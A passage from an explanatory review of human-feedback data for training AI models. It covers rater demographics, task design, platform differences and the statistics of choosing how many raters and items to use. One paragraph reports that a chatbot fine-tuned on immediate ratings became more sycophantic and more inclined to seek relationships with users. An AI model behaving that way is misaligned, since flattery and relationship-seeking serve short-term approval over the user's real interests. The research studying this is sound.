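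They also split D3code's raters at random into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. For example, Egyptian raters responded differently to abusive words in one half, but the difference was not clear in the other. Researchers who had recruited only one of these halves could not have known which of their findings would recur. Splitting the data makes real effects harder to detect, so the effects that didn't recur weren't necessarily false.

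The only rater characteristic linked to ratings on its own in both halves was a moral attitude, the importance the rater attached to protecting vulnerable people from harm. Recruiters can therefore match a pool to the population on age, gender and country and still include too many or too few people with the attitudes that affect their ratings.

The strongest evidence of similarity between groups comes from a study of advice. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, wrote 2,262 short dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, a manager whose team fears layoffs must decide whether to admit being afraid too. They recruited 550 raters, mostly from the US and the UK, and had ten of them judge each dilemma. They calculated how often each group chose the action that displayed a given trait, such as empathy.

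| Trait | US | England | Women | Men | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Emotion regulation | 46% | 50% | 47% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 41% | 43% | 47% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 41% | 43% | 42% | 42% | 43% | 41% |

Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the rates as consistent across groups, and the table supports this for gender and the two main countries. The youngest group chose the empathetic action somewhat more often than the others, but each rater judged about 40 dilemmas on average, so a small number of unusual raters could account for this gap.

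The table also can't show whether the groups agree about particular dilemmas. If 70% of younger raters and 30% of older raters chose the empathetic action in one dilemma, and the percentages were reversed in another, both groups would average 50% despite differing by 40 points on each dilemma.

### How large gaps can explain little variance

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 older and 1,000 younger raters judge the same response. Of the older raters, 550 call it unsafe, compared with 450 of the younger raters. The rest of each group call it safe.

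The gap between the groups is ten percentage points, about four and a half times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The majority verdict also differs between the groups, so a developer would probably label the response unsafe after recruiting only older raters, but safe after recruiting only younger ones.

Yet knowing a rater's age helps very little in predicting their answer. Someone who guessed that every older rater would say "unsafe" and every younger rater "safe" would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If a share *p* of raters say "unsafe", the variance of their answers is *p*(1 − *p*). Overall, *p* is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. The share in each age group differs from the overall share by 0.05, so the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025. Age therefore explains 1% of the variance, and the other 99% lies within the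 age groups.

Larger gaps also explain surprisingly little:

| Older raters who say "unsafe" | Younger raters who say "unsafe" | Gap | Variance explained by age | Correct guesses from age alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 10 points | 1% | 55% |
| 60% | 40% | 20 points | 4% | 60% |
| 65% | 35% | 30 points | 9% | 65% |
| 75% | 25% | 50 points | 25% | 75% |

When two groups are the same size and opinion is evenly divided overall, the share of variance explained by group is the square of the gap between them. The difference in agreement rates is also the gap squared. In the original example, two raters from the same age group agree 50.5% of the time and two from different age groups agree 49.5% of the time, a difference of one percentage point (0.1² = 0.01).

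The largest difference in agreement that Wang and colleagues found, 3.1 points, is what two equal groups would produce if they differed by about 18 points on every item. The 6.2% of variance in D3code would correspond to a gap of about 25 points, and the 1.7% in DICES to about 13, or somewhat less if most raters agreed about the item. These conversions are rough because many of the real characteristics have more than two groups, and the published figures are maximums. But they show that groups can differ by enough to change a safety decision even when demographics explain a small share of the variance.

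The gaps may also be concentrated in a few items. A 3.1-point difference in agreement could come from groups that differ by 18 points on every item, or by about 56 points on a tenth of the items and not at all on the rest. The second pattern is extreme, but other evidence suggests that real differences tend to be concentrated. Saakyan and colleagues found that roughly a tenth of items were culturally sensitive, and many of the effects that Maurer and colleagues found depended on the item. In POPQUORN, for instance, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'.

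*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined which tweets people label sexist and found that 92% of the variance lay between tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Yet the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black raters as for White raters. This ratio implies a small difference on clear-cut tweets but a large one on borderline tweets. If 1% of White raters would call a tweet sexist, it implies that about 5% of Black raters would, but if White raters are evenly split, it implies about 85%.

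Averaging explains why group differences are easier to see in large samples. When ratings are averaged, the variance from personal differences and careless answers shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of raters, while a difference shared by a whole group remains. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in language models' predictions of ratings. Information about raters' demographics barely improved predictions for individuals but did improve predictions of average ratings. Part of that gain may be mechanical, since a model given no information about the raters has little basis for predicting divided opinion.

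Some of the variation within groups comes from inconsistency in individuals' own judgements rather than stable differences between people. In *PRISM-X*, participants scored and ranked the four chatbots in the same session, but the chatbot they scored highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. No demographic information could predict this part of the variation.

Demographics are therefore a poor guide to what one user will like. They matter more to a developer who wants an average that holds for a population, because differences between groups remain after averaging.

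### Values, safety and general quality

People seem to agree more about what makes a response competent than about which values it should express. Before talking to any chatbot, PRISM participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. People may agree about accuracy partly because it is easy to endorse in the abstract.

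Participants' ratings of actual responses partly support this. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, used software to score PRISM responses for qualities such as reasoning, compassion and respect, and tested which qualities predicted high ratings. Well-reasoned and nuanced responses received the highest ratings. The effects of compassion, respect and expressions of shared interests were similar across gender, age and ethnicity.

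Some groups did differ. People under 45 rated toxic responses and responses that told a personal story more harshly than older people did. People who wanted AI to reflect their values put less weight on reasoning and more on curiosity, meaning that the chatbot asked questions to understand them better. Kyrychenko and colleagues used broad categories, such as White and non-White, and required very strong evidence before they reported a difference, so they could easily have missed smaller disagreements or those between particular ethnic groups.

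Groups also differ in their judgements of general quality. HUMAINE found age differences in people's overall preference after ordinary conversations, in most of which they were seeking information, and *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* found an age difference in ratings of helpfulness. How much groups appear to disagree also depends on the responses they can choose from, as the five-country Community Alignment study discussed in the next section illustrates.

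HUMAINE provides much less evidence about safety. Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% on overall preference. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been similarly safe or that everyday conversations rarely test safety. Either way, groups that gave similar safety verdicts in such conversations might still disagree about a dangerous request.

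Safety decisions are also more sensitive to group differences because they often depend on the level of the ratings. General differences in strictness, like those Saakyan and colleagues measured, shift that level but don't necessarily change which of two models raters judge safer.

### Country and language

None of the four main datasets separates the effect of country from the effect of language. HUMAINE recruited in the UK and the US, PRISM recruited only English speakers, and D3code's raters judged English comments. These studies therefore compare people in different countries who work in the same language.

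Running a study only in English lets everyone judge the same text, but it restricts who takes part. In many countries, people who do online tasks in English are probably younger, better educated and more familiar with American media than the general population. If so, the data understate how much the countries' populations differ.

Reading in a second language could also create differences unrelated to values. A rater may miss sarcasm, or recognise an English slur without feeling its full force. D3code found that comment length affected Egyptian raters' judgements differently from other raters'. Reading difficulty is one possible explanation, though the data can't confirm it.

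Even a rater's country can be ambiguous. Someone born in Nigeria who lives in London could count as Nigerian or British. Saakyan and colleagues prioritised a rater's country of birth or longest residence, because a recent migrant may not have adopted local norms. They gave less weight to nationality, partly because people with more than one may report whichever gets them better-paid work.

To separate country from language, researchers could ask bilingual people in one country to judge the same responses in both languages, and ask people in several countries to judge them in a language they share. Without such comparisons, PRISM's results for Brazil, for example, show only how English-speaking Brazilians judge answers in English. For a developer who wants to know how Brazilians would judge answers in Portuguese, switching languages would also change most of the potential raters and might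 change how the model writes.

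## How the task and setting shape the answers

The same people can give different feedback when researchers change what they show or how they ask. So even a company that recruits a perfect sample of its customers can reach a wrong conclusion if the task is unlike ordinary use. Replication research in social science suggests that a study's design often matters more than its population.

### The responses on offer

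Raters can choose only among the responses they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested how much this limits what researchers can learn from preference data. They surveyed 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India) through the polling firm YouGov. Each sample matched the national population by age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also matched it by race.

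The survey used 60 everyday requests, such as how to get over stage fright or what electronics to buy for a young niece. Each participant saw 20 of them and picked the best of four short responses to each. One was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers chose the other three by hand so that two leaned towards opposite values and one was balanced.

For 70% of the requests, the values came from one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. A traditional or survival response scored 0, a balanced response 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression response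 1. Each person's position on a scale was the average of their scores on it.

In all five countries, the scores centred on the balanced position and spread widely in both directions. The distributions looked similar, so on these everyday requests people differed more within countries than between them.

Zhang and colleagues then put the same requests to 21 language models and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to score the answers. In English, nearly all the models came out as secular-rational and self-expressive. Of the people, 59% were more traditional than every model, more survival-oriented than every model, or both.

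Some of that 59% is probably due to chance. Each participant answered about 14 requests, roughly seven on each of the two scales. If people with no leaning picked at random among the three hand-chosen responses, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, and some could easily look traditional. A longer questionnaire would show how much of the spread is real.

The results on sets of responses don't have this weakness. Developers usually produce the options for a comparison by sampling a model several times at random. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses this way, they found that 60–80% of the sets had no traditional option or, on the other scale, no survival option. Their averages across models are somewhat worse, with 85% of sets lacking a traditional response and 70% lacking a survival response. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help, because differently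 worded answers can express the same values.

### Why more raters cannot supply a missing option

A grieving person who asks a chatbot for support may want an answer that draws on faith. If all four responses are secular and the person picks the warmest, the data will show a preference for warmth but not the wish for a faith-based answer. Adding a thousand raters with the same wish wouldn't reveal it either, because they would be choosing from the same secular responses.

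The Bradley-Terry formula has the same limit. The scores of religious responses affect the fit only through comparisons that include such responses. If the data contains no such comparisons, any scores for them fit equally well, and the reward model has to extrapolate from other responses.

Participants can seldom choose a type of response that rarely appears. If each response has an independent probability *p* of being traditional, a set of four contains no traditional response with probability (1 − *p*)⁴. If 85% of sets contain none, *p* is about 4%. Doubling *p* to 8% would still leave 72% of sets without one.

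Negatively correlated sampling makes the responses in a set depend on each other, so that including one makes similar ones less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%, although neither was mentioned in the instruction.

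One experiment tested whether training improves with negatively correlated sampling, which makes a model's responses to a prompt differ more from one another. It used prompts from PRISM and replaced the human raters with an AI judge that always chose the response closer to one particular value, like a pool of raters who all agreed. When the judge chose among randomly sampled responses, the models fine-tuned on its choices expressed the value more strongly than the original model only about half the time, close to chance, even when the responses came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated sampling from one model, the figure rose to around 70–90%. The same judge also scored the results, so the exact percentages depend on how it interprets each value, but the conditions differed only in the responses it had to choose from.

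The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The raters came from a data-labelling platform, not from the YouGov survey, so the data set as a whole is not nationally representative. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

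Designers who use negatively correlated sampling must still decide which differences matter. Asking for responses with diverse values may reveal little about whether people want shorter answers. Even on values, 40% of the sets had no traditional response. The method also makes the choice less like ordinary use, so someone who picks a traditional answer when offered one may be quite content with the secular answer that a chatbot normally gives.

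### Topics and questionnaires

The topic that researchers assign also affects what people reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings from PRISM, where some conversations had assigned topics, and compared only responses to the same prompt. A response one standard deviation longer than its rivals received about 5.6 more points out of 100, and one with more refusals or disclaimers received about two points fewer.

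In conversations about controversial subjects, extra length added about 1.7 points more, and the penalty for refusals was about 1.2 points smaller. The same pool of people was therefore more tolerant of refusals when the instructions asked them to discuss controversial subjects. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the questions and the models' answers changed along with the instructions. Even so, a developer who measured attitudes to refusals only in such conversations would underestimate how much people dislike them in other conversations.

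Asking people directly what they want produces another kind of information. Chen and colleagues built simple text measures for the qualities in PRISM's opening questionnaire, such as figures and names per 100 words for factuality. On average, people who gave a quality more importance did not favour responses that scored high on its text measure any more than other people did, but they did give higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong in that quality.

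The questionnaire therefore captured something about people's judgements, but not which features of a text they would vote for. It also had no question about length, the feature most strongly associated with ratings in the analysis.

### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on six decades of survey research to argue that a rating may not express a preference. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart, as if they had no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types.

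| Type | What the rater does | Typical sign | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a view | Very different scores for the same item at different times | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | New wording changes the score | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
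| Measurement artefact | Misreads the task or pays too little attention | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Reports a view they hold | Similar scores across times and wordings | Use it for training |

To tell a stable view from an answer shaped by the task, researchers can repeat an item later, reword it, or reverse the order of the responses. They can also check whether a person takes a coherent position across several items about the same value.

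None of these checks would reveal that raters understand a criterion differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each can apply their reading consistently. A developer might mistake the resulting disagreement for a difference in values and build personalised models, when clearer instructions would have removed it. Interviews with raters can uncover such differences, as can statistical tests of whether an item works differently in different groups.

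Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two data sets. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs, and in 44 of those 136, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. One participant said "Hello" to a chatbot three times, received the same polite greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

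The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions apply only to ratings already found to be inconsistent, and they depend on the researchers' own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. PRISM's design may also explain some cases, because participants rated several responses side by side. A participant could reasonably give a greeting 100 next to a poor response and much less next to a better one.

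In the other data set, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from wording. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. These three pairs are among only seven, a small basis for estimating how common such reversals are.

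### Who remains after inconsistent raters are gone

Removing unstable raters seems an obvious remedy, but it can change whose views the data represent. For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues measured each rater's inconsistency within themes such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / average variance in random sets of that person's ratings

The random sets contain as many ratings as the theme. A value near 1 means that the person's ratings of requests on one theme are no more alike than their ratings of unrelated requests.

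The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, not the 13.2 that the paper's abstract presents as the effect of filtering.

The researchers also simulated panels of five raters, who decided by majority whether a request was harmful. They report that filtering the raters changed the verdict for 18.6% of requests. In their appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% may combine the two, since the total of 28 would be 18.6% of about 150 requests. Some borderline verdicts would change with any new panel of five, and dropping a random half of the raters would show how many.

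Filtering out inconsistent raters would probably change the pool's demographics very little. Age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics barely predicted inconsistency among the 97 raters in that analysis, although a group that small can't rule out modest differences. The pool's opinions would change much more. Inconsistency correlated with average harm rating at −0.65, so filtering would remove mostly permissive raters, and a table of the raters' backgrounds might not show the change.

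Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that permissive judgements tend to be less stable. But their measure can't distinguish an unstable rater from a discerning one. Someone who rates a worried question about self-harm as harmless and a request for methods as dangerous will have widely varying scores within that theme, while someone who gives every request about self-harm a 90 will look consistent. A filter based on this measure could therefore favour raters who judge by topic over those who judge case by case.

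Repeating identical items is a fairer test, because strict and permissive raters can both reproduce their earlier answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others between each item and its repeat. They acknowledge that it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way produces better reward models.

### Reading and listening

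Developers of voice assistants often convert text data into speech and assume that people's preferences carry over. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) tested this assumption with 100 PRISM prompts and two responses to each. The researchers recruited Americans on Prolific and randomly assigned them to read the responses or to hear a synthetic voice speak the same words. After exclusions, 94 people remained, and about nine in each group rated each response.

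Readers' and listeners' average ratings favoured the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts. Two groups of nine would disagree on some prompts by chance, even if both were reading. The reliability of the averages was 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio, where 1 would mean no noise. If comparisons between responses were as reliable as these averages and the medium made no difference, the two groups should agree on about 78% of prompts. The comparisons are probably noisier than the averages, so the gap between 78% and 53% overstates the effect of the medium.

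A statistical model fitted the ratings significantly better when it let the effect of listening vary from prompt to prompt. Averaging across prompts would have hidden this variation, because listening did not shift preferences in any one direction overall.

Broukhim and colleagues also found that longer responses earned higher ratings in both groups, but the advantage was greater in text (4.9 points per standard deviation of length) than in audio (3.5). Listeners named a winner on smaller differences, with an average gap between the two scores of 28 points, compared with 42 for readers. The second response gained about 2.6 points in both groups. Researchers can cancel out this order effect by randomising the order, as this study did, but randomising a text study would not show what listeners prefer. The audio responses were converted from text written to be read, so the experiment does not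 test answers composed for speech.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of a chatbot before and after they learned how their decision had turned out. The experiment involved 200 people on Prolific and ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about three products and decided whether to buy one. They rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the chatbot again.

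Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. A language model, rather than people, supplied the feedback used to train both chatbots.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
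| Value of the decision to the buyer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Participants who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have concluded that the chatbots were equally good, but their later ratings differed by more than a point. Timing therefore changed the measured difference between the two systems, not just the level of satisfaction, and recruiting more representative shoppers would not have corrected the first result. The problem was unusually easy to detect in these scenarios because participants couldn't see the products' features and soon learned the truth. The outcome of advice about a career or an illness may take years to appear and have many other causes.

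Immediate ratings can also reward flattery. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chatbot on participants' ratings made it more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People preferred the fine-tuned versions in conversations lasting a few minutes, but the experiment did not follow them long enough to show whether they would still prefer these traits after months of use.

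### Reddit, crowdworkers and a public leaderboard

Data sets from different platforms sometimes record opposite preferences. *What's In My Human Feedback?* presents a method for finding the features that best explain people's choices and applies it to seven data sets. Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language. Raters in PRISM and HH-RLHF, the data set from Anthropic's early assistant, disliked both. Visitors to Arena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples in the Arena data improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance, so these votes can affect how a trained model behaves.

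*Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Ratings in PRISM and in MultiPref, a data set that combines votes from experts and non-experts, favoured polite responses, but Arena votes did not. They also did not noticeably favour less harmful responses.

The platforms also differ in what their data can measure. In *Feedback Forensics*, differences in structured formatting, such as headings and lists, were relevant to 71% of comparisons in arena data, 47% in MultiPref and 20% in PRISM. For bold and italic text, the figures were 60%, 31% and 2%. The paper links PRISM's low figures to its focus on values, but the PRISM researchers had also told the models to keep responses under 50 words, which leaves little room for headings. PRISM therefore provides almost no evidence about whether its participants like bold text.

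These comparisons can't show whether the people or the tasks cause the differences. Arena's visitors may be more tolerant of toxic content than crowdworkers, or they may be testing what a model will do, in which case a refusal ends the test. Reddit users vote on what entertains or informs a community, while crowdworkers assess an assistant for a client. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving Arena's prompts to crowdworkers and the crowdworkers' task to Arena's visitors.

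Broukhim and colleagues made a limited comparison between the original PRISM participants, who rated answers to their own prompts, and American readers, who rated answers to prompts written by strangers. The average ratings differed by only 0.4 points out of 100, well within chance. This is some reassurance for studies that use outside raters, although two groups can give the same average score and still disagree about which response is better.

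Studies that pay raters differently also differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues trained the Community Alignment raters and paid them $28–90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Broukhim and colleagues paid $12 an hour for a single session. Neither team varied pay at random, so its effect remains unknown. Paying per task, as Anthropic's early project did, may lead hurried raters to rely more on obvious features such as length. Researchers could test this by paying a random half of a pool by the task and the other half by the hour.

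## How many raters and items a conclusion needs

A human-feedback study samples people from a participant pool and prompts from everything that users might ask. Both samples have to be large enough to support the conclusion, and extra data in one can't make up for too little in the other. Developers often describe their data by the total number of labels (individual ratings or comparisons), which can reach tens of thousands even if a handful of people supplied nearly all of them.

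### Prompts are a sample too

Researchers usually remember that their participants are a sample from a larger population, but often forget that their test items are too. The psychologist Herbert Clark warned of this in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. One researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people on them and finds significantly higher scores for the nouns. Another researcher does the same with different words and finds significantly higher scores for the verbs. Each result would probably recur if the same researcher tested new people on the same words, but the two results can't both be true of nouns and verbs in general.

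Both researchers should have treated the words as a random effect, meaning a sample from a larger set, but they treated them as a fixed effect, as though no other words mattered. Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that ignored the variation between items or between people gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

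Prompts are fixed when the conclusion is only about them, as when a company must pass a test of 100 particular requests. If the company instead wants to know how its chatbot handles medical questions in general, the questions it tests are a sample and should be treated as random. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment had 200 participants but only ten scenarios, so it supports conclusions about other shoppers better than about other purchases. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that anyone repeating such a study should draw new items as well as new people, and often more items than the original had.

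### The variance of an average rating

Suppose raters judge whether responses are unsafe, and the researchers report the percentage judged unsafe. A study with different raters and items would give a somewhat different percentage, because some raters are stricter than others and some items are more severe. The remaining variation, called the residual, comes from particular raters' reactions to particular items and from inconsistency.

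In a crossed design, the same raters judge the same items, which lets researchers estimate the three kinds of variance separately. If every rater gives equally many ratings and every item receives equally many, the variance of the average is

variance of the average = rater variance / number of raters + item variance / number of items + residual variance / number of ratings

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and the 95% margin of error is about two standard errors either way. The formula comes from generalizability theory, a branch of psychological measurement. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes how researchers use the formula to plan a study. They estimate the variances from existing data, then calculate how precise the study would be with the numbers of raters and items they are considering.

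In the hypothetical studies below, raters account for 5% of the variance, items for 25% and the residual for 70%. Every study collects 20,000 ratings, half of which are "unsafe".

| Raters | Items | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | ±5.2 points |
| 20 | 10,000 | ±5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | ±1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | ±11.0 points |

With 20 raters, using ten times as many items barely improves the estimate, because most of the error comes from having so few raters. With only 20 items, even 1,000 raters leave a margin of ±11 points. A researcher who treated those 20 items as fixed would drop the middle term of the formula and report a margin of ±0.9 points, which is correct for those items but only about a twelfth of the margin for items in general.

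### Many labels from few people

The formula becomes simpler if the conclusion concerns only the items in the study, because the item term drops out. The precision then depends on how many labels each rater gives and on the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in ratings that is due to which rater gave them. If each rater gives *m* labels and the intraclass correlation is *ρ*, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for the same number of independent labels by a factor called the design effect:

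design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

The effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the design effect, and it represents the number of independent labels that would give the same precision. The table applies this to 20,000 labels with an intraclass correlation of 0.05.

| Raters | Labels per rater | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of error near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
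| 20 | 1,000 | 50.95 | about 390 | ±4.9 points |
| 100 | 200 | 10.95 | about 1,830 | ±2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.95 | about 10,300 | ±1.0 points |
| 20,000 | 1 | 1 | 20,000 | ±0.7 points |

A researcher who ignored that the same raters gave multiple ratings would report ±0.7 points in every row, but the true margin for the study with 20 raters is seven times as wide.

Twenty raters can never do much better than this. If *n* is the number of raters, the effective sample size is

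*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) = *nm* / (*mρ* + 1 − *ρ*)

As *m* grows, the term *mρ* dominates the denominator and the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of *n*/*ρ*, which here is 20/0.05 = 400. Another 20,000 labels from the same 20 people would raise the effective sample size from about 393 to 396. Nineteen labels per person are enough to reach half the ceiling.

For a yes-or-no judgement with opinion evenly divided overall, even an intraclass correlation of 0.05 means that raters' personal rates of saying "unsafe" have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points (the square root of 0.05 × 0.25). Roughly two-thirds of raters would have rates between 39% and 61%. With 20 raters, a few unusually strict ones can shift the average by several points. The correlation differs from task to task, and so does the ceiling on how many independent labels a group of raters can be equivalent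 to. For 20 raters, that ceiling would be 2,000 if the correlation were 0.01, but only 100 if it were 0.2.

Some psychologists test many people on a few trials each, and others test a few people on very many trials. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* compares the two approaches and concludes that adding people improves a study's chance of detecting an effect more than adding trials does.

Unequal workloads reduce precision further. To account for this, researchers can square each rater's share of the labels, add up the squares and divide one by the total. The result is the number of equally busy raters who would give equally precise estimates about people. The 56 WebGPT contractors, five of whom supplied about half the data, were equivalent to about 18 equally busy ones. For Anthropic's early assistant, where roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, the number is at most about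 31, however many people supplied the rest.

When the same raters judge two methods, their general strictness cancels out of the difference, but they may still favour different methods. Someone who likes long answers will tend to choose the wordier method, and adding prompts won't average out this preference. For preference comparisons, the intraclass correlation therefore measures how much raters differ in how often they prefer one method to the other. If their personal win rates for a method have a standard deviation of 11 points, a study with 20 raters has a margin of error of about ±5 points on the overall win rate, however many prompts they judge.

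The same arithmetic applies when AI models do the judging. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that when a judge model consistently favours one system, adding judges reduces the resulting error but adding test items does not. *Hidden Measurement Error* found that the choice of judge was most often the largest source of variance in its applications, and that repeating the same judgement mattered much less. A developer who replaces forty contractors with a single AI judge gets far more labels, but they all come from one judge.

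### Items against ratings per item

Researchers with a fixed budget must also decide how many people should judge each item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this to reviewing a restaurant by having either 1,000 people try one meal each or 20 people try the same 50 meals. Both require 1,000 meals, but the second shows much more about how opinions of each dish differ.

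Researchers commonly collect three to five ratings per item and take a majority vote. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) trace this habit to a 2008 paper about labelling data to train models rather than test them. Errors in single labels can cancel out over a large training set, but a test has to measure what people think of the items in it.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 117 comparisons between a new language system and an older one, from 41 papers presented at a 2019 conference. In 57% of the experiments, researchers collected three ratings per item. In 69%, they used 100 items or fewer, and in 28% they didn't report how many raters they used. The paper simulated such experiments with realistic differences between raters and between items. Under conditions typical of most of its data sets, an experiment with three raters and 100 items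 could reliably detect a difference only if it was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with unusually low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items took ten or more ratings per item.

Comparing systems of similar quality takes far more data. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) calculated that distinguishing two translation systems one point apart in quality would take at least 10,000 judgements, even from an ideal annotator.

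DICES has over 100 ratings for each conversation, so it can be used to test how well three ratings reflect the whole pool. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) used 112 of its raters. The average of three random raters correlated at 0.72 with the average of all 112, so three raters captured only about half of the variation between conversations (0.72² ≈ 0.52). When the raters were split into two random halves, the halves' averages correlated at 0.95. About 56 people are therefore ample to establish how unsafe this pool considers a conversation, but three are too few.

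### Why the best split depends on the measure

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have used simulations to find the best split between items and ratings per item. Their simulator creates a set of human ratings and two AI models meant to reproduce them. Model A answers exactly as the human population would. Model B is the same except for some added noise, so A is better. The simulator tests whether a study of a given size would detect A's advantage with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good.

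Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings on a numerical scale. Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. When they measured how far each model's average rating was from the human average, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item. Collecting the same total number of ratings on fewer items, with up to 100 ratings each, often improved the results.

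Adding items helped more than adding ratings per item when the comparison counted the items on which A came closer than B to the human average. If A is off by 0.10 on an item and B by 0.12, that item counts for A. If more ratings change A's error to 0.11, A is still closer, so the count doesn't change.

Pandita and colleagues extended the simulation in *Forest vs Tree* to ratings in categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe". They compared several measures, including accuracy and total variation. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation compares the full spread of answers. If 60% of people call an item unsafe and a model does so 80% of the time, the item counts as a match for accuracy, but the total variation is 0.4 (0.2 for "unsafe" plus 0.2 for "safe").

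The table shows the smallest budget needed to detect the better model when noise made up 30% of model B's answers, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

| Data set | Labels needed for accuracy | Best ratings per item | Labels needed for total variation | Best ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
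| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

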